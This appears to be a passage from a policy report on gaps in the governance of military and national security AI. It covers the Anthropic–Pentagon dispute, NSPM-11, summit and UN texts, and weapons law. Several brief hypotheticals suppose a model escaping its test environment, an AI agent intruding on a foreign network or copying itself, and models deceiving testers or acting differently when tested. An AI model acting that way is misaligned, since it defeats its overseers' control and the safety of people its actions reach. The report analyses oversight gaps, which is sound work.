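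### The Anthropic dispute

A supplier's contract can limit military uses of AI that no regulation prohibits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lost the Pentagon as a customer after trying to keep two such limits.

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon and Anthropic came into disagreement in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its internal platform GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to drop these limits and permit "all lawful uses" (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026)). On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" terms from AI vendors generally (Arms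 Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

The two positions differ only over lawful uses. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, and NSPM-11 forbids only surveillance that is unauthorised or unlawful. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out some uses that both documents allow. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

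#### The government's response

Anthropic refused to change its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. They took these steps in late February and early March.

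Officials use this kind of designation against companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. One answer is that replacing Claude safely takes time, but that explanation fits a supplier whose terms are inconvenient better than one suspected of sabotage.

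Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. It upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

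Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law.

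On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026)). The court had not decided whether to grant the request by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling stops it from cutting Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from contractors' unrelated work.

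#### How far a supplier's terms can reach

A supplier can attach contract terms even to a sale for classified intelligence work, an advantage these terms have over the laws discussed so far.

Such conditions are fragile, however. The customer can buy from another supplier, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. A supplier may also be unable to see how its product is used on those networks, and so may never learn that its conditions were breached. Another objection is democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say in a company's terms of use, and a different company could write far worse terms. The Pentagon's supporters are right that an elected government should be able to refuse a product whose conditions it dislikes. But the government could have done so without banning contractors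 from doing civilian business with Anthropic, and the ban is much harder to defend.

NSPM-11 now applies the Pentagon's position across the national security enterprise. A company that repeatedly insists on limits like Anthropic's risks losing its contracts under the termination clause. This risk deters other suppliers from asking for similar limits, whatever the full court decides about Anthropic.

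### Three readings of the memorandum

EPIC thinks NSPM-11 removes guardrails. The memorandum includes a promise to respect constitutional rights and civil liberties, but EPIC finds little in it about how agencies should do so, and nothing to replace the 2024 framework. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because US privacy and constitutional protections also cover noncitizens.

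Nguyen and Horowitz take different views in separate essays in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, sees "more continuity than change". Experts from both parties have long wanted human commanders to remain responsible for military AI, a principle also found in the Biden memorandum, and people already expected an update to Directive 3000.09. Horowitz's doubts are about implementation, because accountability depends on officials who respect checks on their power.

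Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), focuses on who does the testing. Under Biden, frontier model testing went through NIST and was voluntary for companies, and the government pushed for shared international norms. NSPM-11 brings testing in-house and makes assurance a condition of the contract. It includes plans for a dedicated test range and requires the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, to work with the Director of National Intelligence to develop standard methods.

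The public text currently supports EPIC's position more than Horowitz's. The principles have carried over, but the 2024 framework also contained specific bans and procedures, and no public document now provides equivalents for national security systems. The missing governance policy could change this. If it copied M-25-21's requirements for high-impact AI, it would restore testing, impact assessments and monitoring, but not the list of banned uses, because M-25-21 has no such list.

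Nguyen's account is compatible with either view. Testers inside the security agencies can use secret data and realistic missions, which a civilian laboratory often cannot. They are independent of the models' suppliers, but they work for the departments that want to use the models. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and to write the main safeguards into law, including the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but its approval does not make them law.

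### No foreign reviewer on either track

NSPM-11 mentions allies only once. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to collect and analyse information about foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies and partners. It does not require American agencies to disclose anything about their own AI to allies.

The Biden-era documents did not provide for foreign review either. The government promoted common norms, including through a non-binding declaration on military AI, but these norms do not give anyone the right to check whether a state follows them. M-25-21 and Directive 3000.09 also leave review entirely to American officials.

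Other states would need a new agreement to gain the right to examine American military AI, even if Congress abolished the category of national security systems. Domestic rules would still affect how useful that agreement could be, because a government with no record of its AI accidents has little to report.

### How the guidance treats Cases A, B and C

For the company in Case A, neither track regulates the original training. The guidance binds federal agencies and affects developers only through contracts, although separate voluntary arrangements give the government some access to models before release. After the sale, the rules depend on where an agency uses the model. M-25-21 applies if the tax authority uses it to select returns for audit, and the rules for national security systems apply if the Pentagon uses it on a classified network. Both tracks can apply to the same model at once,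 and no compute threshold affects which rules apply.

The ban on unapproved changes could also complicate European supervision of Case A. If the EU's AI Office ordered the developer to reduce a risk, the developer might want to make the same fix everywhere, but it would need the US government's approval to change the copy that American forces rely on.

NSPM-11 expressly permits the defence-only version in Case B. Agencies should adapt commercial AI, but where ordinary commercial products don't meet security or mission needs, they may deploy a customised product or build their own. The memorandum also calls for sharing such technology across the national security enterprise "where possible". A version made for one military command could therefore be used by intelligence agencies with different missions, and its original tests might not cover those uses.

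If the Pentagon lent this version to a civilian agency searching for flood survivors, M-25-21 would apply only if it did not count as a national security system. A system that remained classified would stay under the national security guidance even during the rescue. The EU AI Act, by contrast, would cover the system's use in the rescue.

In Case C, suppose the Department of Energy trains the model in its own laboratories. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally and directs this department to build AI capabilities for national security through the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research. An unclassified version for weather research would come under M-25-21, and a classified version for intelligence analysis would come under the security rules. But M-25-21's main safeguards apply only to high-impact uses, and NSPM-11 requires assurance for AI that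 agencies "adopt". While the model is still in training, nobody has used or adopted it. If it escaped its test environment at that stage, neither document would expressly require the department to report the accident, even to the rest of the US government.

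## Summit declarations and United Nations texts

Since 2023, governments have also negotiated texts on AI at summits and in the United Nations General Assembly. None of these texts gives one state the right to examine another's AI, and most are not legally binding. Their exclusions still influence which questions scientists and diplomats take up and how much governments expect each other to disclose.

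### What the four summits agreed

| Summit | Military or security wording | Who endorsed the text | Main follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | None | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Research network on frontier safety; further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No express exclusion, but some passages cover only models available commercially or publicly | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China attended but is not listed | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes; proposals on risk thresholds |
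| Paris, February 2025 | A footnote limits the text to civilian AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and the EU but not the US or the UK | Platform for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, the UK, China and Russia | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and practices |

The first summit's text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention armed forces, defence or national security. It defines frontier AI by what a model can do and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, which both matter to armed forces, as areas of particular concern.

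In Seoul, governments narrowed some of their promises without explicitly excluding military work. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts from the meeting. Ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Leaders praised AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, for their work on "commercially and publicly available" systems. A model that a state builds for itself and never releases meets neither description. A model that a company sells only to defence ministries is arguably available commercially but not publicly, so the ministers' text might cover it and the leaders' text might not.

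The Seoul ministers also promised to promote external evaluations of frontier models that are developed in their countries and could pose severe risks, with no condition about the models' availability. When they described those risks, they mentioned help with chemical or biological weapons only for "non-state actors", but they also reaffirmed the treaties that bind governments and ban such weapons.

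The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the only summit declaration that expressly excludes military AI. A footnote in the French text, available from the Gendarmerie nationale, limits the declaration to civilian applications and uses of AI and presents this as the approach of the earlier summits. One reason the British government gave for not signing was that the statement did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security.

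The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), from the New Delhi summit, does not repeat the footnote and contains no military or defence wording. The draft that the Council of the EU circulated nine days before the summit has no such wording either. The declaration mentions "security" only as a quality of AI systems. The participants promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", which a government could cite to refuse questions about its armed forces. But few governments would need to, because the declaration mainly takes note of voluntary projects and commits them to little.

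### Why silence can work as an exclusion

Each government decides for itself what it promised in a summit declaration, and it can exclude its military programmes without breaking any rule. No court interprets these declarations, whereas a court may eventually have to decide whether a law that doesn't mention the army applies to it.

Science and technology ministers, who rarely control defence laboratories, spoke for the two host governments at the end of the Seoul summit. The safety institutes that put the summit promises into practice mostly study commercial models. A government can therefore take a full part in the summit process for years without other participants learning anything about its military models.

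The Paris footnote is the best evidence that many participants understood the silence this way. France, China and the EU had all attended Bletchley, and by signing in Paris they accepted that the earlier summits had concerned civilian AI. The United States never endorsed that description, nor did the United Kingdom, which had written the invitation to Bletchley.

The Bletchley Declaration can also be read to cover every developer, including military ones. The governments agreed that "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and an army laboratory that trains a frontier model is plainly such an actor. They listed "nations" first among those with a role in keeping AI safe. The risks they named, including loss of human control over a model, do not depend on who trained it.

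This argument works for responsibility but not for disclosure. The Bletchley governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about dangerous capabilities, but only in a "context-appropriate" way, and their own agenda called for more transparency by "private actors". If a government's military model escaped from a test, the government could therefore say it had never promised to tell anyone, though it could hardly deny having accepted responsibility for safety.

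The New Delhi text gives this argument no further support. It does not mention frontier AI at all.

### The companies' Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made separate promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at Seoul. They promised to assess severe risks, publish a safety framework and set risk thresholds. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British technology secretary described these as thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. More companies had joined by February 2025.

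The commitments make no exception for models that a company builds for a government. They apply to a signatory's frontier models, which the summit defined by general capability, regardless of the customer (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). In this respect the companies promised more than the governments did. A signatory that trains a frontier model under a secret defence contract has still promised to assess the model's risks before delivery.

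But the promises are only politically binding, and only on the companies that made them. They do not cover state laboratories or contractors that never signed. The text also lets each company decide whether a modified version of an existing model needs a new assessment.

The commitment on public transparency also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit for society. National security is not a separate ground, though a company could easily argue that publishing the weaknesses of a military model would increase risk. Companies should still share the details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". For a defence model, the home government is usually the customer, so the ministry that ordered the model may be the only outsider to see the risk assessment.

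The American memorandum NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling military systems. A company might therefore be unable to withdraw a model after delivery, even if it later found that the model exceeded one of the company's own risk thresholds.

### The United Nations and the "non-military domain"

The General Assembly has excluded military AI from its main work on the technology since its first resolution on AI in general. The exclusion began as a definition in one resolution and now restricts two new UN bodies.

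| Text | Exact wording of the limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain" | The AI systems that the resolution is about |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "in the non-military domain" | All the Compact's objectives, principles, commitments and actions |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | "limited to the non-military domain"; "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes" | The resolution and the activities of the panel and dialogue it created |

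The United States led the drafting of the March 2024 resolution, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), excludes military systems in its preamble, where it defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. That definition covers every stage from "pre-design" to decommissioning, so the resolution leaves out the development of military systems as well as their use.

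One paragraph of the resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It refers to "artificial intelligence systems" without the defined phrase, so a lawyer could argue that it also covers military systems. This was probably not the intention, because the rest of the resolution is about sustainable development.

None of the three limits mentions national security, which the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exclude. The UN wording therefore leaves civilian intelligence services, border forces and counter-terrorism police within the scope of the texts. An intelligence agency within a defence ministry could still claim the military exclusion, as it could under the convention. The resolutions do not require anyone to report on these agencies' use of AI, so the wider scope mainly means that states may discuss it.

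#### How the limit on the panel and dialogue developed

The Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that world leaders adopted in 2024, called for an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. States negotiated the details in the first eight months of 2025, and the exclusion of military matters became stricter over the published drafts.

1. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, contained no military limit. It summarised two rounds of consultations with member states.
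2. The second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact.
3. In the United Nations draft of 24 June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes.
4. By 17 July, the United Nations draft extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly kept this wording in August.

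The drafts do not attribute the changes to any state. The United States was behind the limit of March 2024, but that does not show who asked for this one, and many governments have reasons to keep UN bodies away from their armed forces. The change between June and July matters because a limit on the panel's activities leaves it much less room to follow a question into military work than a resolution that "focuses on" civilian AI would have.

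States also weakened the two bodies in other ways. The February paper would have had the panel give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", but the final resolution omits this task. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's 40 experts summarise existing research in one "non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs if they wish. The dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Removing the military limit would let the experts discuss published research on military AI, but it would not by itself give anyone access to a secret programme, because neither body can demand information or visit a laboratory.

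#### Whether the panel keeps to it

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations repeats on its website that the panel will examine AI "in the non-military domain". The CADE Project's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence* describes a slightly wider task that includes the "security impacts" of AI. The two descriptions are compatible if "security" means fraud, cybercrime or terrorism.

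The limit will be harder to apply to general-purpose models. Research on whether a model can find flaws in software, or deceive the people testing it, is equally relevant to a bank and an air force. Nothing in the resolution requires the panel to ignore such research just because armed forces also use the model. The panel could therefore say a good deal about the models used in military systems, as long as it did not discuss the systems themselves.

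The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Opponents of lifting the limit would probably argue that the UN already has a separate process for military AI, which the General Assembly opened in 2024.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the summits also supported a different scientific assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders planned to use the report to guide their policies. The Seoul ministers described the report's subject as the risks of frontier AI.

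Neither Seoul text confines the report to civilian AI. Its scope depends on the technology, not the user, so it can discuss what frontier models could do in military hands more freely than the UN panel can. But the report summarises published evidence, and there is none on models that defence ministries train in secret. The Seoul leaders also mentioned sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, but only "as appropriate", and in a statement about institutes that work on commercial and public systems.

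### The US–China talks

In 2026 the United States and China discussed military AI directly, a subject the broader forums had mostly avoided. In September they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

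Neither announcement defines an incident or excludes military ones. If an AI agent from one country's defence laboratory broke into a network in the other, the first country's government could therefore use the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident. But ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Officials might prefer to report a military AI accident through that separate system, or to say nothing, since neither announcement requires a government to report anything.

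A more specific claim followed in November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports this agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent at greater length, describing two limits. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Only the second would leave room for autonomous drones in smaller operations.

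Both reports rely on Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The understanding covers, at most, the use of military AI. It does not cover how either country trains or tests its models, and it gives neither side a way to check the other. It still covers more than the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

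### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while the UK holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
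- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The announcement does not mention military AI. The Compact's scope will depend largely on what "developers" means. If the term covers only companies, the Compact will have the same limits as the summit texts. If it also covers governments that train their own models, the third aim would amount to outside review of state programmes, which no G20 member has offered.

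Burnham's main argument favours the wider meaning. He warned that AI could soon improve itself with little human direction, and cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute believes, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A state laboratory could cause this as easily as a company could. A compact that exempted state laboratories would also give governments a reason to move the riskiest research into them.

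The G20, however, works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, says Burnham's September speech to the UN combined a new AI defence partnership with the United States and a call for global AI rules, which Trump rejects. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that Britain will use Ukrainian battlefield data to train military AI and plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. A British government with these plans has little reason to demand military inspections from its partners, so the most likely result seems to be a text that either doesn't mention military AI or has a footnote limiting it to civilian uses.

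The UK has not settled the text. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The leaders' summit under the British presidency is in November 2027.

### How the texts treat the three cases

The public model in Case A falls within nearly all of these texts. If the developer signed the Seoul commitments, it has promised to assess the model's severe risks and publish a safety framework. The UN panel can discuss published research on the model. The sale to the defence ministry does not change this, but the Paris footnote and the UN limits exclude the ministry's military use of the model.

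In Case B, the result again depends on who does the extra training. If a company signed the Seoul commitments, they still apply to a defence-only version, although the company could show its assessment only to the government that bought the model. A ministry, or a contractor that did not sign, has made no such commitment. The Seoul ministers' reference to "commercially or publicly available" models might cover the version if a company sells it, but would not if the ministry makes its own copy. The UN bodies may not consider its military use.

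Case C shows most clearly how the general wording differs from the follow-up. A state that trains a frontier model has a "particularly strong responsibility" under the Bletchley text, and under the Seoul ministers' statement it should promote an external evaluation if the model could pose severe risks. But the state has not agreed to let any particular body carry out that evaluation. If the model served only a civilian intelligence service, it would fall within the UN's "non-military domain", and the panel could discuss it once research on it was published. Only the US–China incident channel might bring such a model to another government's attention, and only if the state that trained it chose to call.

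## Which rules and reviewers still reach military AI

Defenders of the exclusions, including those who drafted the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, say that other law already governs the excluded work. That law can be strict about how armed forces use weapons and how intelligence services use data, but little of it covers training or testing general-purpose models. Outsiders can rarely check compliance before something goes wrong.

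### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires the parties to a war to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply whatever technology the parties use, so a commander who shells a hospital because a language model listed it as a barracks has to meet the same standard as one who relied on an old map.

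The core rules of international humanitarian law bind every state, and people who break them can be prosecuted for war crimes. States have also agreed that this law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans stay responsible. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) quotes the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

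Outsiders usually examine military AI after people have died. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so officers who fielded an unreliable model in good faith would probably not be guilty of one. The targeting rules apply only in armed conflict, so they don't cover a military model that escapes from a test in peacetime.

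#### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the main preventive rule. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including China, Russia, France and the UK. The United States is not a party, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires such reviews.

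The duty to review weapons begins during development, before the EU AI Act's rules on finished systems would apply. But each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to disclose the results to anyone.

It is also unclear which AI systems the article covers. A model that steers a drone towards a target is part of a weapon. A model that ranks targets for officers is arguably a "means or method of warfare", while one that summarises intelligence reports probably isn't. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that advises commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. It lists command systems including Defense Llama and Palantir's AI Platform from the United States and the Chinese army's ChatBIT, all three demonstrated by 2024.

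Loss of control can matter in a weapons review, because the law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit to military targets. A cyber agent that might copy itself from an enemy's command network into hospital networks should fail that review. But the reviewing lawyers depend on engineers' tests, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If the engineers tested it only in forests, the lawyers could approve it without learning of the fault.

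General-purpose models also change more often than missiles do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, advises a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. An army whose supplier updates a model every few weeks would have to decide each time whether the update required a new review.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. Since 2017 an expert group has discussed whether autonomous weapons need new rules. Support has grown for a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict all other autonomous weapons.

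Several governments at the talks claim that existing law is enough, and want the group to clarify how it applies rather than add to it. But states don't agree on what the law already requires. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that it implicitly requires human control and judgement over autonomous weapons. The United States considers human control and judgement useful guidance but not an existing duty. India and Israel have questioned whether such control would be necessary in design as well as use. If governments cannot agree on whether the law applies to design, it is hard to rely on it to govern the training of a model.

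#### The 2026 review conference

In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported the Dutch view that this was a significant breakthrough that could lead to global rules. Two months later, the convention's review conference had to decide whether to open negotiations.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations, and a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions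 and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Because the process requires consensus, any party can block the result. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that drafting will begin during the next two years. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen less favorably.

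A binding protocol would also not cover most frontier AI, because the expert group's subject is autonomous weapons. A model that plans campaigns or writes software would fall outside it. A narrow definition of autonomy could reduce the coverage further. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise one influential proposal that counts a weapon as autonomous only if it expands its own capabilities beyond human expectations, which excludes most weapons now in service. The convention also has no inspectors.

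Supporters of a treaty could move to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or negotiate outside the UN, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. But a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it.

### Voluntary rules for military AI

Two sets of non-binding texts cover military AI more broadly. One comes from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

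| Conference | Outcome | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 60 of 96 participating countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 at the close; 45 later | No | No |

The 2024 number is from The Japan Times. For 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported 35 endorsements on the last day, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives the American and Chinese positions at all three conferences.

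The drop has more than one cause. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, support falls as the texts become more concrete.

The conferences touch on dangerous capabilities. According to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, the Seoul text covers the need to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. This concerns misuse by others more than what an army's own model can do. The 2026 text has its own security exception, even though it was written for armed forces. It encourages states to share information on their national oversight "where consistent with national security".

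#### The political declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to rules for developing a military model. It covers development as well as use, and it is not limited to weapons. Endorsing states should:

- conduct legal reviews or take similar steps
- have senior officials oversee the development of high-consequence applications
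- test systems rigorously across their entire life cycles
- be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

Following all of this would protect an army well against many accidents. But the declaration asks for testing within a system's "well-defined uses", and a frontier model has no fixed set of uses. Testing a model as a translator would not show whether it can break out of the network it runs on. The duty to switch systems off applies to deployed systems, so it might not cover an escape during training.

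The text also calls for a state's methods and documentation to be "auditable by their relevant defense personnel", meaning the state's own personnel. Governments promise to publish "appropriate information" on how they implement the measures, and each decides what is appropriate. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported an early count of 47 endorsing states.

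### The UN's work on military AI

The UN General Assembly began a separate process for military AI in 2024 with resolution 79/239. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI. This covers development in principle, but the resolution creates no new duty for developers and doesn't settle which existing rules apply to training.

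A second resolution passed in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States had supported the 2024 text but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Explaining its vote, the United States said it would reject any UN attempt "to assert control over AI".

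The resolution created only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, after which UN staff would write what UNODA calls a "factual summary". The military process has no equivalent of the UN's scientific panel on civilian AI, so it is a poor substitute for letting that panel examine military models.

The Assembly also votes each year on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 156 states in favour in 2025 and 163 in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These votes show how isolated the opponents are but do not bind them. The split is sharper on nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI in nuclear command.

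The UN Institute for Disarmament Research may get closer to the developers. In October 2026 it announced a forum on military AI and began work on voluntary guidelines for industry, though these will not give it access to anyone's model. Its head, Robin Geiss, told reporters that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). All five major nuclear powers have funded the institute's new centre on AI, which is more cooperation than they have shown in the Assembly.

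### Human rights courts and treaty bodies

Human rights courts provide outside review, including of intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), journalists and campaign groups challenged Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic. The intelligence service collected huge numbers of messages and used search terms, called selectors, to pick out those worth reading.

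The European Court of Human Rights did not forbid bulk interception, but it found Britain's safeguards inadequate because a minister approved the warrants instead of someone independent of the government, the warrant applications did not specify the types of selector, and selectors linked to particular people did not need prior approval. The applicants won without proving that anyone had read their messages.

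The same reasoning would apply if an AI model chose which messages to read. Judges could ask who approved the criteria and which independent body supervised their use. They could probably also ask whether an agency had a legal basis for training a model on intercepted messages, because keeping and using people's data interferes with their privacy.

But the first applicants filed their case in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme, and the final judgment came almost eight years later. By then, Parliament had replaced the challenged law. The Court examined rules and procedures but did not test the software. A case like this can improve the safeguards around a surveillance model, but it would not reveal whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A model trained on public text and used only to plan operations might never give anyone grounds to complain.

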